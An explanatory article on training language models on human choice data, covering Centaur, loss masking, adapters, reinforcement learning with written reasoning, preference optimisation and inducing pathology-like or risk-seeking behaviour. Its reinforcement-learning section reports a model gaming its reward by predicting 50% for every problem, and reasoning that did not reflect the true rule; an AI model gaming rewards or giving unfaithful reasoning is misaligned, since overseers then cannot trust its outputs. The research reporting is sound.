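# Fine-tuning language models on decision tasks and testing them as models of human behaviour

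## What it means to fit a language model to human decisions

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train these models on very large collections of text. In recent years, psychologists have also trained them on transcripts of people making decisions in experiments. The trained model then gives probabilities for what a person will choose, and researchers use these to predict behaviour or in place of participants' responses. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* and trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

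Fitting a language model to human decisions is roughly like fitting a line to points. A procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Most of the dispute over these models is about the harder question of what one can then conclude about people.

### A choice as a next token

A person might be asked to choose between two lotteries. One pays 4 points with an 80% chance and otherwise nothing, and the other pays 3 points for sure. The risky lottery pays 3.2 points on average, so someone who cares only about average winnings would choose it, but a real person may well prefer the certain 3.

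Binz and colleagues use this problem to illustrate their data. In the transcript, the risky lottery is arbitrarily named N and the sure one U. The instructions come first, then the two offers, then the words "You press" and the key that the participant pressed, in this case U. The text before that key serves as a prompt, so a language model can predict the participant's choice the way it predicts any other text, by assigning probabilities to the next token.

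One complication is that the model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary. Suppose it gives 0.42 to U, 0.28 to N and the other 0.30 to tokens that are not answers at all. Researchers can rescale over the valid answers only, as Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, do with the formula

P(i | x) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

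where x is the prompt, zᵢ is the raw score that the network computes for token i, and the sum runs over the valid answers. In the example U gets 0.42/0.70 = 0.6 and N gets 0.4. Without the rescaling, a model can do badly merely because it has not picked up that the reply must be one of two letters, a failure that has little to do with lotteries.

The model's policy is the rule that maps a situation to these probabilities. For the prompt above, the policy gives 0.6 and 0.4, but it may give different probabilities if the sure payment drops to 2 points. The idea predates its use with language models. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) defines a theory of risky choice in much the same way, as a function from a pair of gambles to the probability that a person picks the first.

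A model has a policy even before it is given an experiment, and that policy depends on its earlier training. A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next word in large bodies of text. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, for instance by teaching it to follow requests or to reason step by step towards correct answers. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data, which in this field is data about decisions.

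It makes some difference whether the starting point is a base model or a post-trained one. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on responses from 208,021 participants. The base model predicted people better in almost every pairing, although the average gaps were small: 0.11 of a standard deviation for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Overconfidence alone does not explain the result, because the post-trained models were also less accurate, and a model that only sharpened 0.6 into 0.95 would still name the more popular option as often as before. For reasoning tasks, Binz and colleagues favour the explanation that developers reward correct answers, whereas people often rely on rules of thumb.

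### Scoring a policy against choices that vary

The usual measure of fit is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better. If the participant took the sure option and the model had given it a probability of 0.7, the score is −ln 0.7 = 0.357. An even guess between two options scores 0.693 whatever the person does. The measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a model that gave the observed choice a probability of only 0.01 scores 4.605. Researchers average these scores over choices, and training lowers the average.

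Now let 100 people face the lottery, and let 60 of them take the 3 points. A policy that gives probability q to the sure option has the average score

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.6. So the best policy reproduces the proportion, and even that policy scores 0.673.

| Probability given to the sure option | Average score when 60 of 100 take it |
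|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 |
| 0.7 | 0.696 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 |

The best possible policy beats a coin flip by only 0.02 here, and a policy that puts slightly too much probability on the majority choice does worse than the coin. A model that scores near 0.693 may therefore still have learned something. To judge a score, one needs an estimate of how well the choices can be predicted at all, which researchers call a noise ceiling.

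Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, fit a probability instead of a single answer because choices vary both within one person and between people. The figure 0.6 could reflect either kind of variation. Each of the 100 people might take the sure option six times in ten, or 60 people might always take it and 40 never. One choice per person cannot distinguish these populations, and the best possible score is 0.673 for both. If everyone chooses again and the prompt includes their first choice, the next choice is perfectly predictable in the second population but as uncertain as before in the first. The amount of randomness that remains therefore depends on what the prompt contains.

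### Whose behaviour supplies the target

The target choices need not come from people. Centaur was trained on people's choices, with the aim of matching recorded behaviour. Milano and Marocco instead aimed to give a model a pattern of behaviour specified by its designer, which they call behavioural induction. They generated everyday scenarios with four possible responses each and trained chat models always to select an unhealthy one. One version was trained to choose withdrawn or self-blaming responses, based on the diagnostic criteria for depression, and another to choose suspicious ones, based on the criteria for paranoia. Training again minimised the negative log-likelihood of the target answer.

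A designer who wanted a cautious agent could do the same with lotteries by labelling every prompt like the running example with U. Because the labels never vary, the best policy would give U a probability of 1, and the average score could fall to zero, whereas with the 100 people it could not fall below 0.673. A near-zero loss on designed data is good evidence that the model has learned the designer's rule, but it is no evidence that anyone behaves that way. Milano and Marocco accordingly describe their datasets as synthetic constructs, not clinical data. If the designer takes the rule from a theory of human behaviour, the data reflect how people behave only as well as the theory does.

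### Four claims about a fitted model

Suppose a language model successfully trained on human choices assigns a probability of 0.6 to the sure option. Researchers may want to make several claims about the model, some of which are better justified than others.

The most modest claim is that the model predicts the choices of people like those in the data. Testing this requires keeping some participants out of training, since a flexible model can otherwise score well by memorising. Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants in each experiment. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood on these participants' choices was 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for the same language model before fine-tuning and 0.56 for established cognitive models, which are hand-built formulas with a few fitted parameters.

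A larger claim is that the model transfers to people recruited differently or to tasks absent from the training data. Good scores on familiar experiments are weak evidence for this. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned fourteen models on Centaur's training data. On new participants in the familiar experiments, all fourteen beat the study's best model without this training. On eighteen experiments outside the training data, only three did. The transfer test is the one that matters for anyone whose target population (the people they want to use the model to learn about) differs from the people in the training data.

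In simulation, the model produces a whole session, with its own earlier choices in the prompt instead of a person's. Suppose participants face the lottery twenty times and mostly stay with the key they pressed last. A model that has learned only to repeat the last key will predict their choices well, because every prompt contains their real earlier choices. In simulation, the same model will keep repeating its own first choice, almost regardless of what the lotteries pay. A model can therefore predict the next choice well but simulate people poorly, and testing for this requires having it generate whole sessions and comparing them with people's.

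Explanation is the most ambitious of the claims, and it is hard to establish because different mechanisms can produce the same choices. One person may value each extra point less than the last, so that x points are worth x^0.7 to her. The sure 3 points are then worth 2.16 and the lottery is worth 0.8 × 4^0.7 = 2.11, so she takes the 3. Another person may value points at face value but treat an 80% chance as if it were 70%. The lottery is then worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to him, so he also takes the 3. With some randomness added, either account can produce the 0.6.

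We can separate them by dividing both chances by four, so that the choice is between 4 points at 20% and 3 points at 25%. Her preference cannot change, because both chances have shrunk by the same factor. His may change, because if he takes these smaller chances at face value, he values the options at 0.8 and 0.75 and now chooses the 4 points. A fitted model might predict both people's choices on both problems without showing why they made them. Oh and Gobet describe their own models as "not theories of cognition" because the models specify no mechanism. An explanatory claim needs experiments on which the rival accounts predict different choices, and some evidence that the model's computation corresponds to one of those accounts.

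### From networks for gambles to language models

Before language models, researchers fitted ordinary neural networks to choices between gambles, but for a long time these networks predicted poorly. Bourgin and colleagues report results on data from a 2015 prediction competition, where the task was to predict the share of people who would pick a given gamble. A standard network that received only the raw payoffs and probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.0739, compared with 0.0099 for BEAST, a hand-built psychological model. The network had too few human choices to learn from, so they used BEAST to label roughly 100,000 invented problems, trained a network on these, and then fine-tuned it on the human data. This reduced the error to 0.0053, or a typical miss of about seven percentage points.

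They also collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, with 242,879 human judgments on 13,006 problems and about 16 people per problem. With all that data in training, the head start from BEAST made almost no difference. The error was 0.00945 with it and 0.00947 without it.

Peterson and colleagues used 9,831 problems to test which theoretical assumptions reduce accuracy. They built networks that kept the form of a classic theory and learned only its component functions. A network that learned how people value payoffs, but otherwise followed expected utility theory, predicted the majority preference on 81.41% of problems. Letting it also learn how people distort probabilities raised this to 82.33%. An unconstrained network that took both gambles as input together reached 84.81% but offered little psychological insight. They therefore built a more interpretable model, a mixture of two value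 functions and two probability functions, which reached 84.15% and so kept most of the predictive gain.

It was less clear whether the networks had learned about people in general. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) took networks trained on either choices13k, which came from an online labour platform, or laboratory data, and tested them on the other dataset. A network fitted to the laboratory data had an error of 0.0053 on held-out laboratory problems and 0.0277 on online ones. The online participants had chosen closer to fifty-fifty, even when one gamble was plainly better. Thomas and colleagues could account for more than half of the discrepancy by assuming that some online participants guessed and the rest chose more noisily. Part of what a network learns from choices13k is therefore probably how people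 behave on that platform.

All these networks took a fixed list of numbers describing two gambles, so they could not accept a different kind of experiment. Describing experiments in text removes this restriction. In *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (2023, published at ICLR 2024), Binz and Schulz wrote the problems out in words and passed them through LLaMA, a language model from Meta with 65 billion parameters. They left LLaMA unchanged and fitted a logistic regression from its final-layer activations to the human choices, so "fine-tuning" in their paper means fitting one added linear layer. They called the result CENTaUR, a forerunner of the 2025 model.

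In one task, people choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. Dividing the published totals by the 67,200 choices gives an average score (lower is better) of 0.688 for LLaMA without the added layer, hardly better than guessing. The best hand-built model scores 0.432 and CENTaUR 0.386. On choices13k, CENTaUR's lead over BEAST was much narrower, with a total of 48,002 against BEAST's 49,448.

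Binz and Schulz sampled choices from CENTaUR on the slot machines. It fell short of the best available reward by 2.38 points on average, compared with 2.33 for people and 7.21 for plain LLaMA. This was a weak test of simulation, because the observations in each prompt still came from the recorded games. They also tested CENTaUR on a third task that they had not used to fit the layer's weights. Its score, where lower is better, was about a quarter below that of random guessing, while plain LLaMA did worse than guessing. They did use some data from this task to set two tuning parameters, so it was not entirely new to the model. As for explanation, they claimed only that a language model's activations contain enough information to account for people's decisions. A later model, Centaur, extended the approach from two training tasks to 160 experiments and added trainable weights inside the network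 instead of a single layer on top.

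## Training a model on recorded human choices

### From experiment to transcript

Binz and colleagues assembled the 160 experiments used to train Centaur into a dataset called Psych-101. It contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants, written out in about 254 million tokens of text. They selected experiments that had public trial-by-trial data and could be put into words without losing much information. They also wanted a broad range of tasks, so the dataset includes slot-machine games, lotteries, memory tests, category learning and problems that take several steps to solve.

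The researchers transcribed the sessions by hand. They wrote one document per participant, covering the whole session, and kept the instructions close to the original wording, although they simplified some. In a slot-machine game, the document first describes the two machines, B and C, and the goal of winning points. It then records that the participant pressed C and got −8 points, pressed B and got 0, pressed B again and got 1, and so on. Double angle brackets enclose every key the participant pressed so that the training program can find the responses.

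A session averages about 178 choices and 4,200 tokens, but some are far longer and do not fit in every model's context window. Oh and Gobet found that models with a 32,768-token window missed 2.5% of the trials, while a model with a 4,096-token window missed 39.6%.

The transcripts leave out some of the information participants had. In the odd-one-out task, participants looked at pictures of three objects, but the transcript only names them ("tablet", "fox" and "vent", for instance). Binz and colleagues acknowledge that the text format biases the selection against experiments that cannot be expressed in language, so much of perception and motor skill is presumably missing.

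The transcripts also contain little information about the participants. They generally omit age, personality and income, so a model can learn about a person only from that person's earlier choices. On the first trial there are no earlier choices, so the model has to give the same probabilities to everyone who reads the same text. Oh and Gobet point out that the data also don't track individuals across experiments. A model therefore cannot learn from them whether people who gamble on lotteries also take more risks with slot machines. Most participants come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

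The language model may also have seen these data before fine-tuning. Binz and colleagues tested for memorisation of Psych-101 by looking for texts that become suspiciously easy to predict after the first few words, and found no evidence of it.

### What Psych-201 adds

The 208,021 participants in the 2026 comparison of base and post-trained models come from a larger dataset, Psych-201, which Binz and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It holds 25,906,599 responses. This time they issued a public call on social media, and researchers submitted their own data in the same format. The new tasks include deciding whether "bunkpunk" is an English word, spotting phishing emails, contributing to a shared pot of money and judging moral dilemmas about vehicles. The dataset also has more studies of children and adolescents and more comparisons between countries. Records also include facts about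 the participant, such as age, nationality or questionnaire answers. Quality control was lighter with this open approach, since the reviewers checked submissions only for obvious formatting and implementation errors.

Psych-201's wider range of tasks is probably more useful than its larger number of people. Oh and Gobet trained models on a sixteenth of Psych-101, then an eighth, and so on up to all of it. For their largest model, with 14 billion parameters (trainable weights), successive doublings of the data reduced the average negative log-likelihood by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. More participants of the same kind would therefore add little. But every subset contained all 160 experiments, so these figures do not show how much a model would gain from new kinds of experiment. Psych-201 could help to answer that, although it too has data on each person from only one task.

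### Choosing the model to start from

Centaur started from Llama 3.1 70B, a later version of Meta's model with 70 billion parameters. It was built on a language model because these models already contain background knowledge that the transcripts leave out, such as what a lottery is or why someone might prefer a guaranteed payment.

It is unclear how much the predictions depend on this knowledge. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) trained a small model, CORE, from scratch on about 7 million button presses from Psych-201. Its training text consisted only of transcripts of experiments. On sessions held out of training, CORE predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies.

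That comparison favours CORE, because Centaur had trained only on the part of Psych-201 that was already in Psych-101. An ordinary transformer (the type of network behind most language models), also trained from scratch on the newer data, beat Centaur overall, so familiarity with the experiments may account for much of the gap. CORE did worst at reproducing published effects in language and social judgement, where one would expect pretraining to help most because people draw on what they know from outside the laboratory.

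Binz and colleagues found a small advantage for base models, which gives researchers who do start from a language model some reason to prefer one. They measured the advantage as Cohen's d, the difference between two models' average negative log-likelihoods divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and averaged it over experiments. It was 0.11 over models with instruction tuning, 0.14 over models with reasoning training, and 0.07 over models trained to process images. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of around 0.2 small, and all three differences are below that.

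The gap for instruction-tuned models has grown, however, over successive generations of Qwen, Alibaba's model family. It was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so an old result from an instruction-tuned model may understate what a researcher now loses by using one.

The gap also varies by task, averaging 0.06 for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.18 for language tasks, according to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, which reports figures from the same study. Post-trained models normally receive text in a chat template, which marks who is speaking, but Binz and colleagues found that they predicted people even worse with the template than without it, so an unfamiliar prompt format does not explain the gap.

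#### Why overconfidence is only part of the explanation

On tasks with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found lower accuracy after post-training. Overconfidence alone would not explain this, because sharpening a model's probabilities doesn't change which option is most likely. For example, cubing probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and rescaling them gives 0.77 and 0.23. A higher power moves them further apart, but the same option stays ahead. Post-training must therefore have changed the most likely option in some situations. Sharpening may still account for part of the gap in negative log-likelihood, but the accuracy results don't show how much.

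#### Where post-trained models do better

The running example of the two lotteries may be an exception to the rule. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models. In games played over several rounds, such as bargaining or the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the base model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model's in 22. But on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, the post-trained model did better 2.2 times as often as the base model, and in games played only once it did better 4.1 times as often.

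Shapira and colleagues think that post-training shifts predictions towards how people ought to choose. This helps when people behave roughly that way, and hurts once they start to retaliate, return favours or adapt to an opponent. In the repeated games, post-trained models had the advantage in the first round, when there was no history to react to, which fits this explanation. Psych-201 includes both one-shot and repeated games, so the average gap for economic games may be small because opposite effects partly cancel.

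These comparisons all use models not yet trained on human choices, so they do not show that a base model would still be ahead afterwards. Training on human behaviour can undo at least some of the damage done by assistant training. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) examined replies to questions on internet forums, where assistant models wrote longer and less varied answers than people did. Further training on the human replies substantially reduced the difference.

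Binz and colleagues found that Centaur improved on choices in tasks outside its training data by an average d of 0.28, twice the average loss from reasoning training. The improvement seems to come from the human data. In the original Centaur study, Binz and colleagues tested three versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for purposes such as following instructions, role-playing and reasoning, and none predicted the participants better than plain Llama.

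### Computing the loss only on human responses

Training needs a single number to reduce, which researchers call the loss. Centaur's loss is the average negative log-likelihood, or cross-entropy, of the tokens that record what participants did:

L(θ) = −(1/|R|) Σ_{t∈R} ln p_θ(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1})

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the transcript, θ stands for the weights that training can change, R is the set of positions that hold a human response, and |R| is the number of those positions. The model's prediction at each response depends on the instructions, the options and the feedback, but masking keeps them from adding terms to the sum.

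The main reason for masking is that responses make up very little of the text. Psych-101 has about 24 tokens for every choice, so if each response takes one token, only about 4% of the tokens record behaviour. Without the mask, most of the loss would measure how well the model predicts an experimenter's prose. The model would also be trained to predict feedback, such as the −8 points in the slot-machine game. Those points came from a random draw that the experimenters had programmed, so learning to predict them would teach the model about the machine rather than the player.

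There is little evidence that the mask improves predictions. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same model with and without a mask on choices13k, a large dataset of gambles. The mean squared error on new problems was 0.0155 with the mask and 0.0144 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, each of their texts contained only one short problem and the percentages of people who chose each option. Masking may matter more in a long session, where the experimenter's text surrounds hundreds of responses.

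Each choice adds one term to the formula, so a participant who makes 300 choices contributes 100 times as many terms as one who makes three. Long experiments therefore shape the model more than short ones. During training, the model predicts each choice from the person's real earlier choices, so it never trains on sessions that contain its own mistakes, although simulated sessions will contain them.

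The probabilities in the formula cover the whole vocabulary and are not rescaled over the valid answers. The model in the earlier example gave 0.42 to the sure option, 0.28 to the risky one and the remaining 0.30 to irrelevant tokens. If training only moves that 0.30 to the two options in proportion to their existing probabilities, the loss for a participant who takes the sure option falls from 0.868 to 0.511, even though the model has learned nothing about whether people prefer certainty. When a test uses the same unrescaled probabilities, part of the gain over the original language model may come from this shift away from irrelevant tokens.

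### Low-rank adapters and Centaur's settings

Changing all 70 billion weights of Llama would take a great deal of memory and computing power. Binz and colleagues left the original weights alone and added low-rank adapters, which are small sets of new weights attached to existing layers. A layer normally multiplies its input X by a large matrix W. With an adapter, its output becomes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

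where L₁ and L₂ are narrow matrices that training adjusts, and α sets how strongly the adapter counts.

Suppose the layer takes in 8,192 numbers and puts out 8,192, so the matrix W has about 67 million entries. With an adapter of rank 8, L₁ reduces the 8,192 inputs to eight numbers, and L₂ turns those eight into 8,192 small corrections to the output. Together the two matrices have 131,072 entries, or about 0.2% of W. The rank is the number of values passed from L₁ to L₂. A higher rank lets training change the layer's behaviour in more independent ways, but adds more weights to fit.

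Centaur uses QLoRA, which also stores the original weights in four bits each instead of the usual 16. This shrinks 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to 35, so they fit on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The adapters keep the higher precision.

| Setting | Centaur |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3.1 70B, with its weights fixed |
| Adapter rank | 8 |
| Placement | all linear layers of the attention and feedforward parts |
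| Added weights | 0.15% of the original number |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 |
| Batch size | 32 |
| Passes through the data | 1 |
| Training time | about five days on one A100 processor |

Binz and colleagues trained the model for only one pass through the data because longer training made it begin to overfit, meaning it picked up peculiarities of the training participants that did not carry over to others.

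A rank of 8 may not be the best choice. Oh and Gobet varied the rank from 4 to 64 and found that a higher rank can make up for a smaller model, at least on familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters and adapters of rank 64 had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.513 on new participants (lower is better), compared with 0.516 for a model with 14 billion parameters and rank 4. Two fitted models of different sizes may therefore perform alike because their adapters differ in rank, so a comparison should keep the rank fixed or report it.

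### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the choice

A model trained by imitation gives probabilities but no explanation of how a person might have arrived at a choice. Zhu and colleagues wanted both, so they used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model with about 7 billion parameters, and took the human data from choices13k.

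For each pair of gambles, the model writes 12 answers. Each answer contains some reasoning and then a prediction of how many people choose each option. The main reward is

R = 1 − |q − p|

where q is the predicted share of people who choose option B and p is the actual share. The model gets no such reward if its two shares fail to add up to 1, and it can earn a bonus for presenting the answer in the right format.

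Training then compares each answer with the average for its group. Suppose 60% of people take the sure 3 points, and three of the answers predict 50%, 60% and 80%. Their rewards are 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, with an average of 0.9. The answer that predicted 60% is above average, so training makes all its tokens more probable, including those in its reasoning, without checking whether the reasoning is correct. Training also makes all the tokens in the answer that predicted 80% less probable.

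This reduced the mean squared error on new problems from 0.0694 to 0.0148, about the same as imitation achieved. It took much more computation, with 80 hours on four H100 processors compared with about five hours on one A100. The benefit of the extra computation is the written reasoning, so the method's value depends on whether we can believe that reasoning.

#### Does the reasoning matter to the prediction?

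Zhu and colleagues tested this by swapping the reasoning of the original model and the trained one. They removed the final answer from each model's reasoning and had the other model complete it.

| Model that makes the prediction | Error with its own reasoning | Error with the other model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0694 | 0.0212 |
| Trained model | 0.0148 | 0.0695 |

The original model is clearly more accurate when given reasoning written by models trained with reinforcement learning. Reasoning from models trained by imitation did not help it at all, so the effect is specific to reinforcement learning. I would be more confident in the test if the researchers had removed every forecast from the reasoning. They deleted only the formatted answer at the end, and they report that the reasoning sometimes included a prediction, so some of the improvement may come from the original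 model copying a number.

Even if the prediction does rest on the reasoning, the reasoning may be wrong about people. In one control experiment, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human data with invented choices that followed a single rule: the fewer possible outcomes an option had, the more often it was chosen, whatever it paid. The trained model's reward rose to about 0.97 out of 1. Yet complexity, meaning the number of outcomes, rose only from about 16th to about 6th among the themes in its reasoning, behind others that had played no part in producing the data. The researchers suspect that the prompt caused this, because it still presented the task as explaining human behaviour. With real participants nobody knows the true rule, so the same mistake would be hard to notice.

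*Recon* (2026), a paper on predicting what individual users will do, raises the same concern that a reward based only on the action does not require the reasoning to be interpretable or useful for understanding the person. To address this, its method generates several possible explanations and selects those that help predict the user's behaviour. Explanations that pass this test of usefulness may still be false.

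The explanations also depend on what the model knew before this training. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google, the error was 0.0526, compared with 0.0162 for imitation, and the reasoning lacked the comparison of average payoffs that the larger model relied on. They doubt that reinforcement learning would have led a model to prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, if all its pretraining data came from before the theory. A trained model that often mentions risk aversion may do so partly because psychologists often write about it.

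#### Problems with the reward itself

In early attempts, the model learned to predict 50% for every problem. An even split is the most common result in choices13k, so the model could earn a reasonable reward while ignoring the gambles. Several alternative rewards failed to prevent this. The solution was to stop dividing the rewards by their standard deviation within each group, a step in the original algorithm that gives some problems too much weight.

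The reward also needs data on how many people chose each option. Suppose a researcher has only individual choices, as in most of Psych-101, and sets p to 1 when a person takes the sure option and to 0 otherwise. If 60% take it, the expected reward for predicting q is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. The model would learn to predict that everyone takes the sure option. Negative log-likelihood does not have this problem, since its best value is at 0.6 even when the data consist of single choices.

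### Training on contrasting responses

Preference optimisation is another method that developers normally use to build assistants. They show the model two answers to the same request and train it to favour the one that a human rater preferred. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, adapted the method to predict how particular people respond. Their data came from 210 social science experiments and included participants' demographic details.

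To build a pair, they took one participant and found another who had received the same experimental treatment but answered the same question differently. Asked how willing they would be to have a partner from the opposing political party, for example, a 20-year-old might answer 6 out of 7 and a 42-year-old 1. When the prompt describes the 20-year-old, 6 is the preferred answer and 1 the rejected one. The loss is

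L = −E[ln σ(β ln(F′(r⁺|q)/F(r⁺|q)) − β ln(F′(r⁻|q)/F(r⁻|q)))]

where q is the prompt, r⁺ and r⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, F is the original model and F′ the one in training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and E is the average over pairs. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model. A smaller β allows the model to move further from where it started.

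Kolluri and colleagues found that this method predicted individual answers best, while imitation better matched the overall spread of answers. They suggest that the contrasts teach the model finer distinctions between people. Their accuracy measure may also have contributed. It gives partial credit for near misses, so a model that always predicts a typical answer can score higher than one that reproduces the real variety of answers.

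The loss itself can also make a model overconfident. Return to the 100 people and the two lotteries, and suppose that each person supplies one pair. The sure option is then the preferred answer in 60% of pairs. If the original model was undecided between the options, the loss is lowest when the odds in favour of the sure one are

(0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the model's odds for the sure option are 1.5 to 1, which is the correct probability of 0.6. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds are about 58 to 1, a probability of 0.98.

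Differences between groups would grow in the same way. If 55% of younger people and 45% of older people take the sure option, a model trained to the optimum with β = 0.1 would give that option a probability of 0.88 for younger people and 0.12 for older people. Training usually stops well before that point, so the distortion should be smaller. But a researcher who used such a model to compare the two groups could mistake a ten-point difference for a much larger one.

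## Training a model towards a behaviour chosen in advance

Behavioural induction requires no human participants and gives the designer close control over what the model learns. However, it is difficult to justify treating the trained model as a stand-in for depressed patients or cautious investors.

### From trained actions to untrained words

Milano and Marocco wanted to know whether training a model to choose certain actions would also change how it writes. They had the language model gpt-oss-20B write 1,000 scenarios for depression and 1,000 for paranoia. For each scenario, a program picked a symptom from the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, and one of 20 areas of life, such as work or money. Each scenario had four numbered responses, two healthy and two unhealthy. They trained two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, and computed the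 loss only on the number of the chosen response.

They then gave the models openings such as "I feel" and looked at the next word. After training on healthy responses, the likeliest word was "grateful", with a probability of 0.40. After training on depressed ones, the top words were "tired" (0.08), "sad" (0.05) and "nothing" (0.04). To measure the overall shift, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence

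D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the healthy version's probability for token i and qᵢ is the unhealthy version's. It is zero when the two versions agree completely.

| Training | Model | Divergence on psychological openings | Divergence on factual openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Llama | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Depression | Qwen | 1.10 | 0.35 |
| Paranoia | Llama | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Paranoia | Qwen | 1.44 | 0.36 |

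The reported effect sizes (Cohen's d) are large, at 1.28 for Llama and 1.43 for Qwen after depression training, and 2.05 and 1.57 after paranoia training. But they are based on only ten openings. The training also changed how the models continued factual openings such as "The capital of France is", and for the depression-trained Llama the 95% intervals for the two kinds of opening overlap slightly. Some of the distance may come from the healthy version, whose own training may have made its text unusually cheerful.

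Milano and Marocco also gave the models standard questionnaires for depression and paranoia. For Qwen, they trained two control versions, one to pick responses at random and the other to pick negative responses that did not come from any diagnosis. The figures below are the average probability that each version gave to answers indicating the condition.

| What Qwen learned to choose | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire |
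|---|---|---|
| Healthy responses | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressed responses | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid responses | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Random responses | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Generally negative responses | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The most informative control is the generally negative version, which scored almost as high on depression as the version trained on depressive symptoms, with overlapping intervals. A high depression score therefore doesn't show that the model has learned anything specific to depression. The evidence for specificity is that the depressed version stayed low on paranoia and the paranoid version stayed low on depression.

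Milano and Marocco argue that the models learned only actions and produced the matching feelings themselves. This seems too strong, because feelings of worthlessness were among the target symptoms. In one of their examples, the person turns down a party for fear of bringing everyone down. The model had to recognise and select such sentences, though it never had to write them.

High questionnaire scores may also come from a model describing its own trained behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. One training example, reported by Quanta Magazine (2025), was choosing a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The same 2026 paper also describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained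 GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly generated weights, which it could then report fairly accurately. Random weights don't describe any group of people, so a model's answers about itself can match its choices without resembling anyone's psychology. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that training a single rank-1 adapter, which has very little capacity, was enough to produce this kind of self-description.

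### Writing a risk attitude into the logits

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, set a more exact target. They asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, by answering A or B. At the usual sampling temperature of 1, the model's raw scores for the two answers, the logits u_A and u_B, determine the odds:

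ln(P(A)/P(B)) = u_A − u_B

Economists use a formula of the same form for people who choose noisily between options, with utilities in place of logits. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat each logit as a utility V multiplied by a scale factor κ, plus a constant that is the same for both options. The constant cancels, which leaves

u_A − u_B = κ(V_A − V_B)

Logits convert exactly to odds, but treating them as utilities is an assumption. An option may also have a higher logit merely because it is listed first. To remove this effect, they presented every pair in both orders and took half the difference between the two logit gaps.

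Their utility function is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures risk aversion. With β at zero, only the expected return counts.

Suppose portfolio A returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and B returns 10% with a standard deviation of 40%. The term in brackets is 136 for A and 1,700 for B. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two targets for β, 0.0001 and 0.0045. With κ set to 1, the targets lead to opposite choices:

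| | β = 0.0001 | β = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 5.99 | 5.39 |
| Value of B | 9.83 | 2.35 |
| Logit gap, A minus B | −3.84 | 3.04 |
| Probability of choosing A | 0.02 | 0.95 |

An investor switches from B to A at a β of about 0.0026. With many other pairs, both targets would lead to the same choice. For example, if A returned 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and B returned 12% with a standard deviation of 20%, the choice would be B under both targets.

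The main part of the training loss penalises the difference between the model's logit gap and the gap given by the formula, so the model learns which option to prefer and how strongly. Other terms penalise inconsistencies, such as favouring one label when both portfolios are identical, or changing the odds between A and B when a clearly worse third portfolio is added.

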